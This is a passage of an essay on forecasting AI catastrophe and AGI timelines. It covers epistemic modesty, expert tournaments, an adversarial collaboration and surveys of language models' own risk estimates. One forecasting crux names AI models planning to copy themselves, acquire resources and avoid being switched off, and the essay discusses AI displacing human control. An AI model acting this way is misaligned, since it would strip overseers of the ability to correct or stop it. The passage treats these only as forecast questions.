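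We can check this with a common way of scoring forecasts, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver scores 0.16. If it isn't, they average 0.40 and Oliver scores 0.36. Oliver beats their average score either way, so Adam, who has no reason to think he is nearer the truth than Beatrice, should expect to do better with Oliver's number than with his own.

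This seems to ask Adam to ignore what he knows about leaf shapes. Lewis replied that Adam's 80% estimate already reflects that knowledge. If Adam averages the two numbers and then moves back towards 80% because of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice.

Averaging estimates helps more as the number of people grows. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, their average is usually closer than almost every individual guess, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of one guess.

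Lewis's practical rule was to find the people who plausibly know most about a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He asked anyone who thinks the experts are biased, "How are you better?" Economists, for example, may let politics affect their judgement, but amateurs may too, and amateurs know less economics. He suggested that someone with a powerful new argument show it to the experts, who should change their minds if it is as strong as she thinks.

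This advice is uncomfortable for people on both sides of the AI debate. People who think one simple point refutes the case for danger usually find that worried researchers have known about it for years, and people convinced of the danger by a single thought experiment usually find that sceptics have already heard it. Lewis thought that even people known for successfully defying the consensus were wrong more often than not, though they did better than chance.

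### Who counts as a peer?

Using other people's estimates requires deciding who the peers and experts are, which for some questions takes most of the effort. Lewis gives the example of a person in the early 1940s who wonders whether bombs will soon become vastly more powerful. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. She should trust the physicists, but to see why, she has to understand that the question is really about physics.

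A group's members may also have joined it because of what they already believed. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, probably because believers are more likely to take up the subject. The same problem applies to AI safety researchers, who have thought most about AI catastrophe, but many of whom entered the field because it already worried them.

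Lewis's compromise is to work out for yourself which considerations matter, and defer to others on each one. Astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed with rocket scientists about the speed it required, but they weren't experts on whether a rocket could reach it. This approach suits Carlsmith's chain of premises because no group is expert on all of them. Machine-learning researchers know most about when capable systems will be affordable, while economists and political scientists may know more about who would deploy them and how governments would respond to a disaster.

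Adam and Beatrice are also an unusually simple case because they presumably started from much the same prior. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), which covers similar ground to Lewis's essay, explicitly assumes this in its basic case. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people can't disagree if they have identical priors, know each other's probabilities, and know that they are all rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that assuming identical priors is a problem in practice.

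Disagreement over priors is a serious problem for claims about future AI. Ramsey and de Finetti allow two equally rational people to start with priors of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for the same claim. If their estimates differ only because of those priors, neither estimate shows that the other person made a mistake. But few people can defend their exact prior for an event that has never happened, so someone who learns that well-informed people started elsewhere has a reason to hold her own prior less firmly.

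Averaging peers' estimates can also be too cautious if they have seen different evidence. Suppose two people both begin at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises her estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while averaging their estimates gives only 80%. Averaging is right when they have looked at the same evidence and made different mistakes in judging it.

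The mistakes have to be separate as well as different. If n equally good judges have errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With no correlation, 100 judges are worth 100. With a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 3, and a million judges would be worth hardly more. People who worry about AI have often read the same essays and know each other, and people who don't may share habits of thought too.

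Modesty can make this worse. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's view, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie's own view is 40%. If he averages it with the others' current numbers, he gets 60%, but the three original judgements average only 53%, because he has counted Adam's opinion twice, once directly and once through Beatrice. Lewis suggests that each person keep two numbers, one for how things look to her and another for what she believes after taking account of others. She should usually publish the first, so that other people can combine it with theirs, and rely on the second herself. This also answers the worry that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred, because a researcher can think a theory is probably wrong and still pursue it to find out.

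Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, the view he defends, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He recommends being modest about everything except modesty, and concedes that this is inelegant.

The biggest difficulty for AI is that nobody has a track record on questions like these. We trust the average guess about the jar because somebody can open it and count the sweets. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that closed soon, and in one large forecasting competition the average question stayed open for 214 days. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, most evidence about human forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that closed within two years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that experts beat simple base rates on some types of question even over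 25 years, although they were much less accurate than over short periods. So forecasting skill may decline over longer periods without disappearing, but nobody knows how much of it remains for questions about 2100.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and they worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

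The median answers about AI were far apart.

| By 2100, because of AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, a wider category that includes extinction | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other extinction risks, including nuclear and biological ones, but the gap was much larger for AI.

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much, despite rewards for persuasion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) thought this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon show whether they were right. In support, they reported that the participants most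 worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The pattern in the forecasts is ambiguous. Someone who believes AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable than today's systems should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Two groups with different priors could also both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree, if neither saw new evidence. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to excuse, because a modest person has to know what her peers believe before she can move her estimate towards theirs.

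Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that even clever people probably couldn't take in an unfamiliar subject in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute tested this by giving a smaller group more time and a single subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament, and 11 researchers who were worried about AI. To find the worried researchers, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Because the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly,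 the gap between the two groups shouldn't be read as the gap between superforecasters and experts in general.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

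The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a world in which machines hold all the power but billions of people survive. In the discussion under Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction, which he thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

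| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
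| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two ranges still didn't overlap at the end. The most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

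Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group said that many would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and his critics have the same disagreement.

It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborators to fail to converge. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed after such collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

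If an outsider follows Lewis and splits the difference between the two groups, her estimate depends on how she averages them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives about 1.7%. As with his forecasts, the ordinary average is the right one for a bet. Under Lewis's rule, she should also have little confidence in any answer when the experts divide like this. She can reasonably conclude that an estimate as low as 0.01% or as high as 90% needs a special reason.

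### Where the two groups part

Both groups thought AI would very probably become very capable by 2100, and the sceptics' median was slightly higher. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045. The sceptics expected this more than three centuries after AI had surpassed people at most mental work. Rosenberg and colleagues listed this delay among the things they would most like to understand. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need physical abilities, that a long tail of tasks would still require people, or that society would respond to early warnings.

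The 40% and 30% for the next thousand years are surprisingly close. They are estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being to below 4 out of 10. Nobody can forecast a thousand years ahead, and participants on both sides stressed how little confidence they had, so their agreement is weak evidence about the real risk. But it shows that the sceptics didn't think lasting harm from AI was absurd. They found the claim extraordinary mainly because of its deadline. One of them said that a 1% risk was high.

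Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to views that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that other species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. People use both as reference classes for setting priors, and after eight weeks of discussion the two groups still had no agreed way to choose between them.

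The groups also differed over how much to trust theory. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting and wanted demonstrations. Participants considered a scenario in which, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned side agreed that someone had found a solution in principle to aligning AI with human aims. In that case, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%.

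Hume would have sided with the sceptics, and the record of long arguments about the future gives them some support. But theory is the only possible source of warning about a danger that hasn't appeared yet, so ignoring theory until there is a demonstration would fail if the first clear demonstration came too late. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others, which would be more useful on this question than more debate.

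### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main claim. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the group forecast the 33 most promising that would be settled by 2030. For each, they estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and what they would think about catastrophe by 2100 if it was.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 10. The concerned group's median estimates were 25% with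 that finding and 23% without it, a factor of only about 1.1. They apparently thought models with these abilities were almost as likely to appear if the world avoids catastrophe as if it doesn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much a typical pair of opponents could expect the answer to this crux to narrow the gap between their estimates. The pair started 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer would reduce that to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

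This is partly because a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, since otherwise she should change it now. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't think it more than 10% likely that she will be at 1% or above in 2030. She could be wrong about that, and a surprise might move her a long way. But the sceptics expected only modest changes even after a surprise. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate would be 1.3%.

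The most informative crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If that happened, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

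So both groups practised modesty, but mostly towards their own members. Lewis's argument can't fix this unless the groups agree on how to identify peers, and neither has a track record on this subject that the other has to respect.

The crux about self-copying models stays open until the end of 2030. By late 2026, AI systems could work alone on much longer tasks than in 2023. That is a good reason for someone who gave a "yes" 1% then to give it much more now, but completing long coding tasks in a test doesn't show that a model could support itself and avoid being switched off in the outside world. The effect on the main question would also be small. If a typical sceptic now thought a "yes" as likely as not, her earlier answers would put her at only about 0.55% on the main question.

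### How forecasters did on AI progress

Some of the questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the 172, including four about AI. Three asked about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025, while the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

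| Probability given in 2022 to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Bayes' rule lets us use the table to judge whom to trust on this subject. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the results were independent, but one burst of progress produced all four. A factor of about 2.5, the ratio of the averages, is closer to the right figure.

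The tournament's other questions give no reason to prefer the experts in general. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People who expect fast change will seem to be good forecasters in a field where change turns out to be fast. In climate technology, the experts expected even more progress than the superforecasters did, and there was less than either group forecast. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

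Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, and such rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as Lewis would expect, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

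The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

The zero correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The least and most accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and with 38 questions it is hard to separate skill from luck. We would expect a zero correlation if short-run skill doesn't carry over to the long run, but also if it does and the test was too crude to measure it. The result does undermine one common argument for scepticism, that the best forecasters are the least worried, since that wasn't true in this group.

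Forecasters' accuracy on AI progress deserves some weight when judging their estimates of when AGI will arrive, because both draw on much the same judgement. It deserves far less weight when judging their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. By 2023 the sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental work this century, so learning that AI was ahead of schedule would change their reasoning little. Their low estimates of catastrophe depended on what they expected to happen after AI surpassed people, and no forecasting question that has closed so far tests those expectations.

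### Forecasts of AGI side by side

There is more agreement about AGI than about catastrophe, although the forecasts use different definitions.

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
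| The same survey, other respondents | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 9% by 2030 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1% by 2030 |
| Davidson's count of failed years, from the end of 2026 | AGI | 2.6% by 2036 |

The gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from how questions were worded within a single survey, so differences of a few years between surveys mean little. The AI Futures group forecasts when AI will be able to replace programmers, which could happen well before AGI, so its dates belong in a separate list.

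If the panel's 20% accumulates evenly between now and 2039, the chance by 2036 is about 15%. This is roughly six times the prior from counting failed years, as one might expect, since the panel's members know about recent progress.

Lewis's argument works better here than it does for catastrophe. The panel has a precise definition, the event is closer, and people who answer such questions have a track record, though a short one. Someone whose own estimate for 2036 is 1% or 70% should ask what she knows that most of the panel don't. If she can't name anything, she should move her estimate a good part of the way towards theirs.

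The panel answered in 2026, when its members could already see that forecasters had underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025. A reader who shifts the panel's dates earlier for that reason may be repeating a correction the forecasters have already made. The next set of tournament questions closes in 2030 and will show whether they did.

### Asking the machines

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He took the question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, and ran every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

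The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The researchers' answers were about five times as spread out as the models'. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

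Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements, and he is right not to. Agreement this close would be impressive among 241 human experts who had worked separately, but developers train language models on much of the same text, including published polls of experts on this question. About 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have relied on them without mentioning them. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for correlated judges gives all 241 the weight of about 1.1 independent judges.

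The Bayes factor is close to 1 for the same reason. If the real risk were 0.1%, the models would still have learned from the same polls and probably given much the same answer. A person who has already taken account of the survey of researchers should therefore hardly change her estimate after reading Kauk's. She also needs to watch for models' answers that reach her indirectly. If people ask a chatbot about the risk and report its figure as their own opinion, the next survey will count the old polls again, just as Charlie counted Adam twice.

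Two of Kauk's findings don't fit the idea that models simply repeat published estimates. The estimate rose with a model's price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same estimate but a higher upper limit. Perhaps more capable models weigh the arguments better, or perhaps they only reproduce the pessimistic part of the literature more faithfully. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether it still gives the same answer.

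## Combining priors and evidence in a worked assessment

A person who has chosen a prior, judged the evidence and heard other people's estimates still has to combine them into one answer. Suppose Dora, Emil and Farah are assessing the claim that somebody will have built AGI by the end of 2036. They agree on what counts as AGI and judge the evidence the same way, but start from different priors. Their numbers are illustrative.

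Dora starts at 1%. Emil starts at 8%, Davidson's central estimate in 2021 based on the history of effort on AI. Davidson's estimate assuming no AGI by 2025 was 4.6%, so 8% is now on the high side. Farah starts at 30%, as Clara did when she gave equal probability to each factor of ten in the waiting time.

| | Prior | After a Bayes factor of 4 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
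| Emil | 8% | 26% | 47% | 90% |
| Farah | 30% | 63% | 81% | 98% |

Dora and Farah begin 29 percentage points apart. Evidence that multiplies their odds by 10 leaves them 72 points apart, although they agree about all of it. After a factor of 100 they are still 47 points apart, and it takes a factor of about 900 to put all three at 90% or more. Farah's odds remain 42 times Dora's. Their probabilities converge only when the evidence for the claim is strong enough to make even Dora's odds very high, or the evidence against it is strong enough to make even Farah's negligible.

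The evidence in late 2026 is much weaker than that. The judgements about time horizons, the pace of research at Anthropic and the rest gave a combined factor between 1 and 15, with a middle value of about 4. Across that range, Emil's final probability could be from 8% to 57%. With the factor fixed at 4, the three priors give final probabilities from 4% to 63%. The prior therefore matters at least as much as the evidence here, and Dora and Farah should spend some of their time discussing why one of them expected AGI to be so much harder than the other did.

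### Doubt about which prior is right

Emil may not be sure that 8% is the right prior. If he finds all three priors equally reasonable, he can average them to get a prior of 13%. A Bayes factor of 4 then raises his probability to 37%.

He should update the weights on the three priors as well as the priors themselves, because the evidence bears on both. Rapid progress is less surprising to someone who expected AGI soon, so the weight on Farah's prior should rise from 33% to 46%, while the weight on Dora's should fall to 25%. If he updated each prior separately and averaged the three results with equal weights, he would wrongly get 31%.

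Davidson gives an example of how fixed weights lead to a contradiction. Suppose you give equal weight to the hypotheses that a button makes a sound on half of all presses and that it never makes one. You are then 50% sure that you will never hear a sound. If you keep the weights equal after every silent press, you give each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. This contradicts your 50% confidence that you will never hear one.

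### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mixing matters far more when one of the priors is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a safety report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can give only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. For a catastrophe X and an argument A, the probability a reader needs is

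P(X) = P(X given A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X given A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose the chance of a flaw in the report's argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion.

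Flaws in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also discuss a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared might turn the Earth into an exotic kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

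The analysis did contain a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, so finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimate.

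Some probability estimates are so small that almost any doubt about the reasoning behind them matters more than the estimate itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If there were a one in a trillion chance of a flaw in the reasoning, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster given a flaw, the combined probability would be 10^-24, more than ten million billion times larger. Ord and colleagues praised the collider's safety case for using three arguments, so that the second and third would still give protection if the first failed. Adding a second independent argument increases a reader's confidence more than making the first argument's estimate twenty orders of magnitude smaller.

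The same formula applies to AGI. Suppose Hana believes that AGI by 2036 would put her among the million most influential people who will ever live. The sampling argument about the hinge of history gave that a prior of 1 in 100 million, and she gives AGI by 2036 the same prior. But she is only 90% sure that this is the right way to reason, and if it isn't, she thinks 10% is a sensible prior. Her overall prior is

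0.9 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%

Hana therefore starts with nearly the same prior as Dora, and the tiny number barely affects the result. To keep her prior at one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure of the sampling argument and of its connection with AGI. Few people are that sure of any philosophical argument, and this one has respected critics.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate by arguing that one in a billion can rise much more than it can fall. They also considered the chance that their own argument was wrong. Even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

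### Where the formula stops

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, made a better objection to refusing to give very low probabilities to claims one feels unsure about. Suppose a charity claims that one donation will save 10^50 lives, and a donor doesn't feel confident enough to put the chance below one in a million. She then expects to save at least 10^44 lives, so her uncertainty has made her sure that the donation is a spectacular bargain. Her rule can't work for every claim, because ten million mutually exclusive claims can't each have a one in a million chance of being true.

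This is a good objection to the donor's rule, but the formula doesn't require that rule. It includes the probability of the event if the argument fails, which is sometimes still tiny. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has miscalculated the odds of a ticket in a lottery with a million numbers. A mistake would be no reason to favour that ticket, so its chance of winning stays near one in a million. Similarly, a flaw in the reasons for doubting the charity would be no evidence that it can save 10^50 lives.

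Hana's case is different because she has a reasonable fallback prior. Without the sampling argument, AGI is an ambitious technology that a large scientific field is trying to build, and priors for such technologies run to several per cent. Anyone who uses the formula to argue that a claim deserves more than a tiny prior has to defend the fallback figure, since nearly all of the answer comes from it. If Hana's fallback were 0.1%, her overall prior would be 0.01%.

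Ord and colleagues note that the formula works the same way for estimates close to certainty. Suppose somebody extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can do tasks that take people a year, argues that AGI must follow, and gives it a 99% chance by 2036. Emil thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and he would stay at 8% if it isn't. His estimate is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 8%, or about 54%. If the claimed chance were 99.99%, his estimate would rise by only half a percentage point. To end above 90%, he would have to be about 90% sure that the trend will continue and that test tasks are a good enough guide to everything else people do.

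### One chain or several views

Karnofsky drew a broader distinction in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, takes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows, as Karnofsky did in his own chain of estimates for the most important century. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives imply and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, however extreme their conclusions.

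His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation a little more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then discounts for her doubts. She halves the vaccine figure twice, leaving a quarter of it. She cuts the space figure by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it easily can be given how many people might live in space. A cluster thinker picks the vaccine charity because it has a solid estimate, the better organisation, expert support and a good track record for its type, while the space charity has one enormous and uncertain estimate.

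Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a conclusion that depends on a chain of them. Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that must hold for it to be worth signing up to have one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival, and gave each a 50–80% chance. Multiplied together, these give a probability between 0.1% and 11%. If just one condition deserves 1 in 100,000 instead, the combined probability can't be much more than one in a million. Cluster thinking also resembles good forecasting systems, which combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating.

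He also argues from impaired judgement. A drunk man who reasons his way to jumping off something high shouldn't use the same reasoning to decide how much to discount that conclusion. He needs a limit that no argument can override. People who are sure their judgement is sound may still be wrong, and someone who has just concluded that the next decade will decide the course of history has more reason than most to check whether theirs is.

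The case for sequence thinking is that it makes assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them, and can reach true conclusions that no familiar pattern would suggest. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later thought extremely important, including some concerns about global catastrophe, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He thinks that most people give far too much weight to what seems normal and that the world needs more sequence thinking. He would use it to explore and discuss a question, and use cluster thinking to make the final choice.

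In his more formal essay, he gave each model of the world its own margin of error. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, a standard way of combining the models weights each by one over the square of its margin. Suppose a solid estimate is 1 unit of good, give or take 1, and a speculative one is 100, give or take 100. The speculative estimate gets one ten-thousandth of the solid one's weight and raises the combined estimate from 1 to about 1.01.

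This works for quantities with no upper limit, where an uncertain estimate can be astronomically wrong. It is less suitable for a probability, and Karnofsky was defending cluster thinking as a way to make better decisions, not to form accurate beliefs. But Emil can borrow the idea of a fixed limit. His own estimate is 26%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts implies about 15% by 2036. (The panel's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so its figure for his stricter claim might be a little lower.) The average of the two is about 20%. He could also include the extended time-horizon trend, which gives 99%, at a weight of 10% and split the rest equally between the other two estimates. The result would be 28%, and it would hardly change if the trend gave 95% or 99.9%.

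### Counting progress twice

Emil should leave the trend out and stay at 20%. The trend is already the main source of the Bayes factor of 4 behind his 26%, and the panel's members knew about it when they answered, so moving to 28% would count METR's measurements a second time.

The mistake is larger when someone takes a recent forecast as a prior and multiplies its odds by a factor for recent progress. Suppose Emil starts from the panel's 15% and applies his factor of 4. His odds rise from 15:85 to 60:85, a probability of 41%. His estimate has almost tripled, although he has no evidence that the panel lacked. Averaging the panel's figure with his own is fine, because both are judgements of the same evidence and averaging doesn't count it twice.

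A prior that deliberately ignores the evidence avoids the problem if its user knows exactly what it ignores. Davidson lists what his prior leaves out: everything AI systems have achieved, estimates of how far we have come toward AGI, comparisons between the design of AI systems and that of the brain, and AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive. His prior does include the number of researchers and the growth of computing power. So Emil may multiply the 8% by a factor for time horizons, but if he adds a factor of 2 because companies now spend so much on computing, he counts that growth twice and goes from 8% to 15% without having looked at any AI systems.

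Sources can share evidence even when no one multiplies them together. In 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compared several forecasts for 2036. A survey of researchers implied about 20%, a method based on the cost of training a model the size of a human brain gave more than 10%, and Davidson's prior gave 8%. But part of Davidson's figure also came from comparisons with the brain's computation, so its agreement with the brain-based method is weaker evidence than it seems.

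### Changing the prior after seeing the answer

Suppose new evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises Dora's probability from 1% to 50%, which strikes her as absurd. She decides that her prior must have been too high, changes it to 0.1% and ends at 9%. She still says the Bayes factor is 100, but she has moved from her original 1% as if it were 10. If she always lowers her prior enough to avoid a result she finds absurd, no evidence will convince her.

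Farah can make the same mistake in the other direction. With a factor of 4 she gets 63%, which feels low for something she is sure is coming. She remembers some reasons for optimism, raises her prior to 50% and gets 80%.

People sometimes find real mistakes in their priors late in the process. Dora might discover that she had left most of the successful projects out of her reference class. She should correct that, but also ask whether she would have looked for the mistake if she had liked the answer.

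Davidson openly adjusted his inputs when their results looked unreasonable. He asked what probability a prior would have given in the past, before the evidence he meant to leave out existed, and rejected Laplace's rule on that basis. He also considered combining a first-trial probability of 1 in 10 with a 20% initial probability that AGI is impossible. After 64 years of failure, this would have made him 67% sure that AGI could never be built, and he found so large a shift implausible. These are good checks because neither depends on how anyone feels about the final figure for 2036.

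### What to write down

The simplest way to guard against both errors is to write down the prior and the evidence it includes, then the factors, before multiplying. A written record also lets other people see where they disagree.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He said it would come earlier if AI sped up its own development, and later if computing power ran short around 2028 or present systems had some basic limit. Part of his probability for dates after 2045 covers the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and part covers the view that AI is a normal technology.

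The list is clear and easy to criticise, but it doesn't separate the prior from the evidence. His dates imply about 55% by the end of 2036. Someone who agrees with Emil that the evidence has a factor of 4 would have to start at 23% to reach that. Someone who starts at 8% would need a factor of 14. A critic who thinks 55% is too high can't tell which of these to argue with. (His definition is also easier to meet than Emil's, which explains some of the difference.)

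Emil's record could look like this:

| Entry | What Emil writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2036, AI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost |
| Prior | 8%, from past effort on AI, including growth in researchers and computing; 1% and 30% are also reasonable |
| Evidence | Combined factor of 4, mostly from time horizons and faster research at Anthropic; anything from 1 to 15 is defensible |
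| His own estimate | 26%; from 4% to 63% with other priors, or 8% to 57% with other factors |
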